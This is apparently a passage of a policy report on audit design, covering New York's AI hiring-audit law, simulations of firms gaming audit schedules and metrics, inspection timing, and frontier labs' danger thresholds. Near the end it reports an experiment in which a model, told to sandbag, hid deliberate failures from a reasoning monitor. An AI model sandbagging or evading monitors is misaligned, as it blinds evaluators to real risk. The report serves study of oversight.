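In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, they counted 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

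The missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't carry enough weight in hiring for the law to apply. It might have sent notices by email, or put its audit where the students couldn't find it. Others might have been unaware of the law, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*. They could count the employers that showed they were complying, but not the employers that were required to comply. Of the 26 firms that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

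The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but they may not be typical of hiring tools. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio may give evidence to someone who wants to sue for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. If we apply the deterrence rule for the shop's vendor to these employers, the gain from hiding a bad result includes the cost of any lawsuit that hiding it might prevent.

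Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to early November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Counting audits rather than individual ratios could explain much of the difference from the earlier figure. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one.

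Missing demographic data can make it unclear whether an impact ratio is above or below 0.8. In the rule's example, 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% and the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

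Some audits contained little information about how the tool treated real applicants. The rule lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these reports, the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, and in others the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Even when an audit used real data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

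### Enforcement by complaint

The Department relies on complaints, and Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. But a candidate who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints at the time of their study, and Gerchick and colleagues still knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

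In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% never reached the Department. In 32 published bias audits, the Department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

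The Department's miss rate is unknown because the 17 were only potential breaches. If all 17 were real and included the one the Department had found, it missed 16 of them. The Department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, says the Department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the Department's priorities. This prediction covers the whole agency and doesn't establish how many employers will be penalized under Local Law 144.

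The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has changed too. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects rather than intent. But in December 2025 New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State courts had largely accepted these claims already, so the amendment probably changes the incentive to hide a bad audit less than it seems.

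### Does a yearly interval suit a changing tool?

The rule's deadline depends on the date of the last audit, and the rule does not separately require a new audit when the vendor changes the tool. If a vendor releases a new version every month, eleven of every twelve versions are released and replaced between yearly audit dates. A later audit may include data from those versions, but it can combine the data from different versions.

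Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in each half of the year, and the tool selects 50% of each group through the end of June. An update then lowers the women's rate to 30%. Over the whole year, the rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, so an audit of that year's data gives a ratio of 0.80. The version now in use has a ratio of 0.60, but that audit allows the employer to keep using it for another year. An audit just before the update would have given a ratio of 1.0.

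Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also lets auditors exclude particular periods if they disclose the choice. In this example, leaving out the second half of the year would change the reported ratio to 1.0. A vendor that knows the audit date could also time its updates around it.

More frequent audits would find the change sooner, but each would cover fewer applicants. An employer with 200 male and 200 female applicants a year would have about 50 of each per quarter. If the tool treats men and women alike, the chance that an audit shows a ratio below 0.8 at the median would rise from about 2% with yearly audits to about 32% with quarterly ones. Pooling data across employers would reduce this noise but would hide differences in how they use the tool.

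For many updates, a better supplement to the yearly audit would be to run the old and new versions of the tool on the same stored applications. The auditor could then see which candidates the update moved across the employer's cut-off, without waiting for new applicants. The vendor could pay for one comparison and share it with every customer, although employers with different cut-offs would need separate results. The yearly audit would still help find changes in who applies and how employers use the scores.

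The published audits don't show how much bias the yearly interval has allowed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have missed the deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new audit somewhere the researchers didn't look. Some of the follow-ups that were found appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. The audits also lacked version numbers or other information that would show whether the tool had changed substantially.

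The yearly interval can't explain the low number of audits in 2023, because Wright and colleagues searched within about four months of the law taking effect, before any employer's second audit under it could have been due. Narrow scope, weak enforcement and employers' reluctance to publish are more plausible causes. Requiring quarterly audits would have produced more reports from the 18 employers that had posted one, but it wouldn't have made the other 373 post anything. It also wouldn't have corrected the median cut, which would give the same 1.0 every quarter for a tool whose ratio at the employer's cut-off was 0.33.

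Better enforcement would not reveal a harmful update made the day after an audit, because the employer would still be complying with the law. To measure the effect of such updates, researchers would need audits that identify the version tested and the dates of the data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring both, along with a public archive so that employers can't replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done.

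## Audits of firms that can adapt: fixed schedules, random visits and targeted inspections

New York employers choose when to have their hiring tools audited, so a vendor can often anticipate the date. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated what a firm could do with that knowledge. They had in mind the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to report on their content moderation every six months. The simulation covers 12 reporting rounds, or six years.

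### Twelve reports and a tolerance for error

In each round the firm reports a fairness figure between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and the number of records behind it. The auditor checks some rounds, learns the true figure for those rounds, and objects if the gap between the two figures is larger than

ε + 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported figure, n is the number of records and ε is any extra allowance the regulator grants. The second term is the usual 95% margin of error. The main simulations set ε to zero.

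Suppose the firm reports 0.50 when the true value is 0.45. With 1,000 records the tolerance is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031, so an audit catches the overstatement of 0.05. With 100 records the tolerance is 0.098, and an audit misses it. An honest firm with few records needs the wider margin because its figure varies more by chance, but in this simulation the firm decides how many records to use, so it can widen the margin by using fewer.

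Burnat and Davidson tested five audit plans against several ways of cheating. The table shows when the auditor first caught a firm that overstated its figure by 0.05.

| Audit plan | Firm overstates in every round | Firm overstates only in rounds it knows are unaudited | Firm overstates in every round and reports on 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | Round 6 | Never | Never |
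| Every third round | Round 3 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | Round 2.3 on average | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with at least 500 records required | Round 3 | Never | Round 3 |
| Rounds 5 and 9, then every round once a gap looks suspicious | Round 5 | Never | Never |

A firm that knows the audit dates can tell the truth in those rounds and overstate in the others. If the auditor checks every third round, the firm can overstate in eight rounds. Choosing the dates at random made no difference, because the firm learned them before the first round.

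The minimum sample size prevents a firm from widening its own tolerance by sampling fewer records. If a firm cuts its sample from 1,000 records to 100, even auditing every round would miss an overstatement of 0.05. At 500 records the tolerance is 0.044, which is narrow enough to catch it. When the reported figure is near 0.5, catching an overstatement of d requires about 0.96/d² records, or about 385 for an overstatement of 0.05 and 2,400 for one of 0.02.

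The rule flags the firm for using too few records, but the people left out are still missing from the report. If the figure covers 100 of 1,000 affected people, nobody has checked how the system treats the other 900. The rule also flags honest firms that have fewer than 500 users to report on. Burnat and Davidson suggest that an auditor could look at how a firm's sample changes over time, since a sudden fall from 1,000 records to 100 is more suspicious than a steady 100.

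The last plan in the table starts with two scheduled audits and escalates to checking every later round if an audit finds a gap above 0.04. Against a firm that always overstates, this leaves four rounds unchecked, compared with eight when the auditor checks every third round. It takes eight audits instead of four, but a firm whose audited reports are accurate gets only two. The plan still fails to catch the firm with 100 records. According to the paper, escalation never starts in that case, but the reported harm total matches four unchecked rounds, not ten, so the extra audits probably took place and missed the overstatement too.

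More audits also mean more false alarms. Each audit has about a 5% chance of flagging an honest firm because its figure is off by chance, and with four audits 16.5% of honest firms got at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold reduced this to 4%, but the auditor then took about a round and a half longer on average to catch a firm that calculated five versions of its figure each round and reported the best one.

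These results come from a simulation. Burnat and Davidson based its settings on summary figures from published studies of the EU's database of moderation decisions, and didn't fit it to any platform's own records. They wrote the cheating strategies in advance, and the simulated firm keeps cheating the same way after an audit catches it. The runs shown in the table make detection somewhat too easy, because the firm's figure has no sampling error. With ordinary sampling error, one audit of 1,000 records would catch an overstatement of 0.05 nearly 90% of the time.

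### Keeping the dates secret

Burnat and Davidson expect secret audit dates to change the result, although they didn't simulate them. Suppose an auditor checks four of the 12 rounds. A firm that knows the dates can overstate in the other eight without risk. If the auditor instead picks the four rounds secretly and at random, a firm that overstates in one round has a one in three chance of being audited in that round. The chance that at least one overstatement is audited rises to 86% if the firm overstates in four rounds, and to 99.8% if it overstates in eight.

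If the auditor picks exactly four rounds, though, the firm knows after the fourth audit that no more are coming. The auditor can avoid this by deciding separately before each round whether to audit, with a one in three chance each time. The number of audits will then vary, but every remaining round could be audited. The chance of catching at least one of eight overstatements is 96%, slightly lower than before.

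A firm might still risk a single overstatement. By the deterrence rule for the shop's vendor, a one-in-three chance of an audit is enough to deter this only if a firm that gets caught loses at least three times what it gains by overstating.

### When random visits beat regular ones

Keeping inspection dates secret matters less when a firm can't improve quickly before an inspection. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality changes slowly and partly by chance. Effort makes high quality more likely, inspections reveal the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. The regulator wants the firm to always make full effort, with as few inspections as possible.

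The firm's incentive to make an effort today depends on how much of the benefit will remain at the next inspection. The benefit shrinks over time because quality can change again before the inspection and because the firm cares less about distant rewards. Suppose 61% remains after six months and 37% after a year, which is a decay rate of 1 a year, and that effort is worthwhile only if the firm expects at least half to remain.

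With regular inspections, the incentive is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. Half of the benefit remains after 8.3 months, so the regulator has to inspect at least that often. With random inspections at a constant rate, the expected wait is the same at every moment, and an average of one inspection a year is enough. The regulator therefore needs about 31% fewer inspections if it makes them random. For a decay rate d and a required share q, the longest regular interval is

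ln(1/q)/d,

and the lowest random rate is

dq/(1 − q).

Regular inspections cost more here because they give the firm more incentive than it needs shortly before each visit. They also encourage what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing", in which a firm works hard before the visit and relaxes afterwards.

Regular reviews can be better when the regulator mainly wants information. A random inspection may come a week after the last one, when quality has probably not changed. If parents use the results to choose a school, or an aviation authority uses them to find faults before a crash, an inspection is more useful once there is something new to learn. Varas and colleagues point out that US aircraft are inspected at set intervals, while restaurant hygiene inspections are usually random. Random visits make sense for restaurants because a kitchen is easy to clean the day before an inspection.

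When both aims matter, the best plan can combine the two methods. Every firm first gets a period without inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. In the example, a three-month break would require inspecting 28% of firms when it ends and the others at random times, once a year on average. The average gap between inspections would be 11.6 months, so the plan needs only slightly more inspections than a fully random one.

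In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a firm can switch freely between honest reporting and overstatement from one round to the next. Honesty in one round has no lasting effect, so known audit dates give the firm no incentive to report honestly between audits. An announced review could still encourage steady work on things that may take months to improve, such as a developer's training data or security systems. The model of Varas and colleagues assumes that inspections reveal quality perfectly, that the regulator sticks to its plan and that the firm cares about its reputation rather than fines.

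Other assumptions give different answers. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball (2023) considers an employee who will lose their job if an inspection finds them not working. Regular inspections are best if work mainly brings a breakthrough closer, and random ones if it mainly delays a breakdown. Much safety work mainly delays breakdowns. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that regular inspections can achieve the highest possible compliance when the firm reports its own violations. In their plan, the inspector suspends visits while the firm admits that it isn't complying.

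### Swapping content for versions that score better

Secret dates don't help if a firm can improve its true score without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a platform that recommends posts to a protected group such as children. A detector gives each post a harm score from 0 to 1, and the regulator accepts the platform if the posts it shows average 0.20 or less. The platform can often show the same harmful material with a different caption, thumbnail or wording, and some versions score much lower than others.

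One of their examples has ten versions of seven posts. The table shows the three versions that matter most at this limit.

| Version | Detector's score | Score after the repair | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless post | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful post, original version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful post, altered version | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

If the regulator uses the detector's scores directly, the platform does best by showing only the altered harmful post. The platform's average score is then 0.15, so it passes even though everything it shows is harmful.

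The repair is to group equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the harmful post now score 0.95. If the platform shows harmful posts a share h of the time, it must satisfy

0.95h + 0.14(1 − h) ≤ 0.20,

which limits h to 7.4%. Switching between versions no longer changes the score, so the platform can pass only by showing less harmful content.

Using the group's average score instead of its highest would also remove the gain from switching, but it would allow 14.6% harmful content. Using the highest score also guarantees the regulator a limit on harmful content, whatever the platform values. In the example, every harmful post has a group score of at least 0.85, so a platform with an average score of 0.20 can show at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, harmful content.

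The repair makes the score coarser, because versions that had different scores now share one. It resembles the clustering that Viswanathan and colleagues used for rewards, but it groups posts by meaning rather than by how close their scores are. Ordinary rounding would usually give the altered harmful post and the harmless one the same score, because they score 0.15 and 0.14.

Burnat and Davidson also tested 500 randomly generated sets of posts. With direct scoring, the platform's best choice was always almost entirely harmful. Group scoring cut the harmful share to 11.6% on average, and by more than 76 percentage points in every set. Burnat and Davidson chose the scores, the harm labels and the platform's preferences, so these numbers don't measure how much real platforms could gain. In another example, they took the groups from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors,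 but still made up the scores. Group scoring reduced harmful content from 47.2% to 17.2% in that example.

The repair needs a reliable list of groups. If the auditor groups a news report with the abusive post it quotes, the report gets the abusive post's score. If a harmful version is in a group the auditor has labelled harmless, the guarantee doesn't cover it. If that group's highest score is low, the platform can then show the version often and stay within the limit. High average agreement among the people who label the groups isn't enough, because the platform can concentrate on the few mistakes. The detector must also recognise at least one version of each harmful post. If every version of one post scores 0.05, the guarantee becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which rules out nothing. The paper doesn't cover platforms that invent versions not on the list.

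### Checking the most profitable claims

An auditor who handles many claims also has to decide which ones to check. Das and colleagues give a formula for a case in which people report a category and receive more for a higher one:

audit rate for claim k = (payment for k − u)/(penalty for k),

where u is the most that a false claim can be worth on average. To make lying unattractive to everyone, the auditor sets u just below the lowest honest payment.

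Suppose an agency pays $100, $200 or $300 a month to people with low, medium or high needs. The penalty for a false claim is the payment plus $150. Among 1,000 applicants, 600 have low needs, 300 medium and 100 high. Nobody gains by falsely claiming low needs, so the agency doesn't have to check those claims. To deter false claims of greater need, it must check (200 − 100)/350, or 29%, of medium claims and (300 − 100)/450, or 44%, of high claims. If everyone is honest, this takes about 130 audits. Checking every claim at the same rate would take 444, because the rate would have to be high enough to deter the most profitable lie.

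The agency can publish these rates, as long as applicants can't tell which individual claims it will check. But preventing every lie isn't always worth the audits it takes. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants really had high needs, the agency would need at least 400 audits to deter at most 100 people from lying. Das and colleagues show that the best plan sometimes lets people in the lower categories claim a higher one.

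A fixed budget creates another difficulty. Suppose the agency can afford 150 audits. That is enough if everyone tells the truth, but if all 1,000 applicants claim high needs, each claim has only a 15% chance of an audit. A false claim is then worth 300 − 0.15 × 450, or $232.50, which is more than an honest medium claim. Lying by everyone makes lying safer for each person. The budget is too small to rule this out if it is no more than

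number of applicants × (highest payment − second-highest payment)/(penalty for the highest claim),

which is 222 audits here. Below that level, the paper's advice is to spend the whole budget on the highest claims. This may not make people honest, but it recovers the most money if they all claim the highest payment.

With 250 audits, the agency could announce that it will use them all on high claims if it receives too many such claims. If everyone claimed high needs, a false claim would then be worth $187.50, so people with medium needs would do better telling the truth. Das and colleagues prove that a plan that reacts to the overall mix of claims can prevent lying by everyone in this way.

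When the agency pays for each audit and has no fixed budget, it can keep its announced audit rates however many high claims arrive. The best fixed rates then do as well as any plan that changes rates in response to claims. The proof requires that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments, and that no applicant is large enough to affect the overall mix. It doesn't cover a single firm that reports repeatedly, so it isn't an argument against increasing audits after a suspicious report.

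The right audit plan also depends on how finely payments distinguish between claims. If every accepted claim earns the same amount and faces the same penalty, a firm has the same incentive to lie about each one, so checking them all at the same rate minimises its gain from lying. The shop pays its vendor $10 for every solved conversation, so it has no reason on these grounds to check some claims more than others. If it paid $20 for difficult cases, it should check those more often unless the penalty was larger too.

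Das and colleagues also varied the number of categories from two to 200 in a simulation. The agency's results improved quickly as it moved beyond a few categories, and then hardly changed. The results fluctuated slightly because each new category can also create a new false claim. The model assumes that audits are perfect and that people calculate their gains correctly, so it is of little help in choosing the best number of categories for a real programme.

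### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

These models predict what firms would do under given assumptions. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested what extra inspections did in practice. The experiment doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The regulator inspected the other plants as usual.

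Plants assigned extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, Duflo and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, such as plants with emissions five times the legal limit.

The main explanation is that the regulator was already choosing its targets. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to fit a model of how the regulator and the plants behaved. From that model, rather than from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, they estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

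The effect of extra visits also depends on the penalties. In the working paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extremely polluting plants. Random visits were less likely to reach these plants, so the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group. A plant slightly over the limit could expect to lose little from a visit, so doubling the number of visits gave it little reason to change.

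The experiment is compatible with the case for secret random dates. Burnat and Davidson's simulation is about when to check a single firm, while the regulator in Gujarat had to choose which of many plants to visit. The regulator could visit the worst plants ten times a year and still keep each date random and secret, which prevents them from preparing. Choosing firms at random, however, uses many visits on those with little to hide.

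AI regulators could use the same combination, but they may find it harder to choose targets. Even Gujarat's regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator of a new kind of AI product may have no past inspections and would have to rely on complaints, the number of people affected or the developer's own reports. It could begin by inspecting firms at random, use the results to decide where to concentrate, and keep some random visits in case its first impressions were wrong. A regulator with only five developers to inspect can visit all of them and should think more about which systems to test and when.

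A pollution inspector can take a sample from a chimney, but an AI system's fairness figure depends on which people and records the firm includes. Minimum sample sizes and rules about equivalent content therefore matter more for AI. However, an auditor with access to a model can run thousands of tests without travelling, so frequent checks may be much cheaper than they were in Gujarat. If regulators still fine only the worst offenders, though, extra checks may have as little effect as the extra inspections did there.

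A poor choice of auditor can also make a good schedule ineffective. *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, another study in Gujarat by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that private auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates a similar conflict of interest, and keeping the audit date secret won't help if the auditor is willing to report a failing result as a pass. A regulator could guard against this by repeating a small random share of the auditor's tests.

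## Frontier AI developers: danger levels and testing schedules

Most tests of the most capable AI models take place inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run many tests on a new model and reduce the results to a few danger levels, which they use to help decide how tightly to guard the model and who can use it.

### From test scores to a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI applies them separately to biological and chemical weapons, to cyberattacks and to AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

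In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Critical means it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores on four tests of laboratory knowledge with "indicative thresholds" for High, which OpenAI based on human experts' performance.

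| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because it trains the model to decline some questions that it might be able to answer. Astra passes three of the four thresholds when refusals count as successes and two when they don't. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment adds the equivalent of 16 right answers. Astra would have needed 10 of those to reach 80%. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, and it accepts that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

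Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the version adopted in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds in its tests that a model should cross before it reaches those levels.

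### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (*zero-days*) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It isolated its test environments, restricted network access, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described the evidence as preliminary. The company announced the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*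 (2026) and began releasing Astra two days later, limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

"Cannot rule out" therefore worked as an extra level between High and Critical. OpenAI tightened its internal controls 25 days before it gave Astra the higher rating.

The benchmark scores alone could not have settled the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But it had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in its attacks.

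OpenAI's experts also gave Astra widely used software to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a well-defended operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

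The security firm Irregular found less capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Differences in the targets may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and ran it at its highest effort setting, as a determined attacker might.

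OpenAI's definition requires "many" well-defended systems but sets no number. A strict reader could have kept the assessment at "cannot rule out" based on one browser, one operating system and Irregular's mixed results. Most of the internal controls would have been the same.

The label also leaves out how uneven Astra's abilities are. On another internal test, it broke into four of five runtimes (programs that run other programs) but only five of 14 file readers. The "High" label also doesn't show how much earlier models had improved. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had the same label months later. Both labels describe what a model can do, so a customer can't tell from them how much risk remains once the safeguards are on.

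### Claude Opus 5.5: above CB-1, below CB-2

Anthropic assigned Claude Opus 5.5 a danger level largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to be below CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two models differed only modestly in its tests, and Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

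Ruling out a danger level because of particular weaknesses makes sense when a task has many steps. Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole task 59% of the time. If its chance on one step is only 30%, its average over the steps falls from 90% to 78%, but it completes the task only 20% of the time. The margin is fragile for the same reason, since a later model that fixes the weak step would succeed three times as often with an average only 12 points higher. A user who already knows how to do that step wouldn't need to wait for the later model.

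Comparison with an earlier model can also hide gradual progress. If each model scores three points more than the last, every difference looks small, but the fourth successor is 12 points above the original. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this model's ratings were also based on those of earlier models. Opus 5 passed the thresholds that earlier models had passed and stayed below the others because it was about as capable as Mythos. thezvi considers this reasonable, but objects that the tests of autonomy are *saturated*, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

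Anthropic had already faced that problem with Claude Opus 4.6. One experimental setup produced a 427-fold speed-up on a task whose threshold was 100-fold, according to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Anthropic then decided, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions, that the model was still below the autonomy threshold.

The definition of CB-2 has changed as well. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. In version 3.3 of the policy, the test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording sets a higher threshold, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without being able to replace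 a world-leading specialist. Someone comparing two "not CB-2" verdicts would need to know which wording applied to each.

Despite the verdict, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 more than the minimum protection, releasing it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model in two configurations. Fable is the one for general use.

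### A score of 47 and a threshold of 50

Suppose a developer's threshold is 50 and a new model scores 47 with a standard error of 4. The threshold is 0.75 standard errors above the score, so the chance that the true value exceeds it is

1 − Φ(0.75) ≈ 23%.

This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the developer has no other information about the model, though it usually has some. If the trend in earlier models had led it to expect a score of 40, with a standard deviation of 4, combining that forecast with the test score would give an estimate of 43.5 with a standard deviation of 2.8. The chance that the true value exceeds 50 would then be about 1%. If the trend had led it to expect 54, the chance would be about 57%, even though the model scored below the threshold.

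Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error to 2. With the same score of 47 and no other information, the chance would fall to 7%. But if the test scores every model three points too low, the chance is 50% regardless of the number of questions. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better tools, better prompts or longer runs might bring out abilities that its tests missed.

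A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that Astra can sandbag, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Still, the 16-point drop is far larger than the sampling error in most of these tests.

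### Acting early and what it costs

A developer can allow for these errors by acting before the score reaches the threshold. In the example, if the developer adds safeguards at 43.4 instead of 50, a model scoring just below 43.4 has about a 5% chance of being over the real threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin of this kind.

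| True value | Chance of safeguards if the trigger is 50 | Chance of safeguards if the trigger is 43.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (below the danger level) | 11% | 66% |
| 53 (above it) | 77% | 99% |

The lower trigger catches nearly every dangerous model, but it also puts safeguards on most models near the threshold that don't need them. When a model has a 23% chance of being over the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio could be far higher.

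Protection still has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) may have to review a flagged action before the task continues, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A filter that stops a defender from finding a flaw can make other people's systems less safe.

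Developers can loosen a filter later if it proves too strict. Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The size of the cut suggests that the first filter was much broader than Anthropic thought necessary by August. It doesn't show what the early filter prevented, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Anthropic has again accepted more false alarms with Opus 5.5, choosing what it calls a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it works to reduce them.

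A developer can respond to a coarse label with several levels of access. Anthropic lets verified security professionals and biology researchers apply for broader access, and OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities in stages. This makes early restrictions less of a burden on the people most likely to have a legitimate use, provided that the company can verify them quickly.

### Publishing the scores behind the label

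A reader who knows only that a model is below a threshold of 50 can't tell whether it scored 47 or 20. The label "below 50" is enough for an engineer choosing which safeguards to switch on, but a regulator deciding whether to prepare for the next model needs the score.

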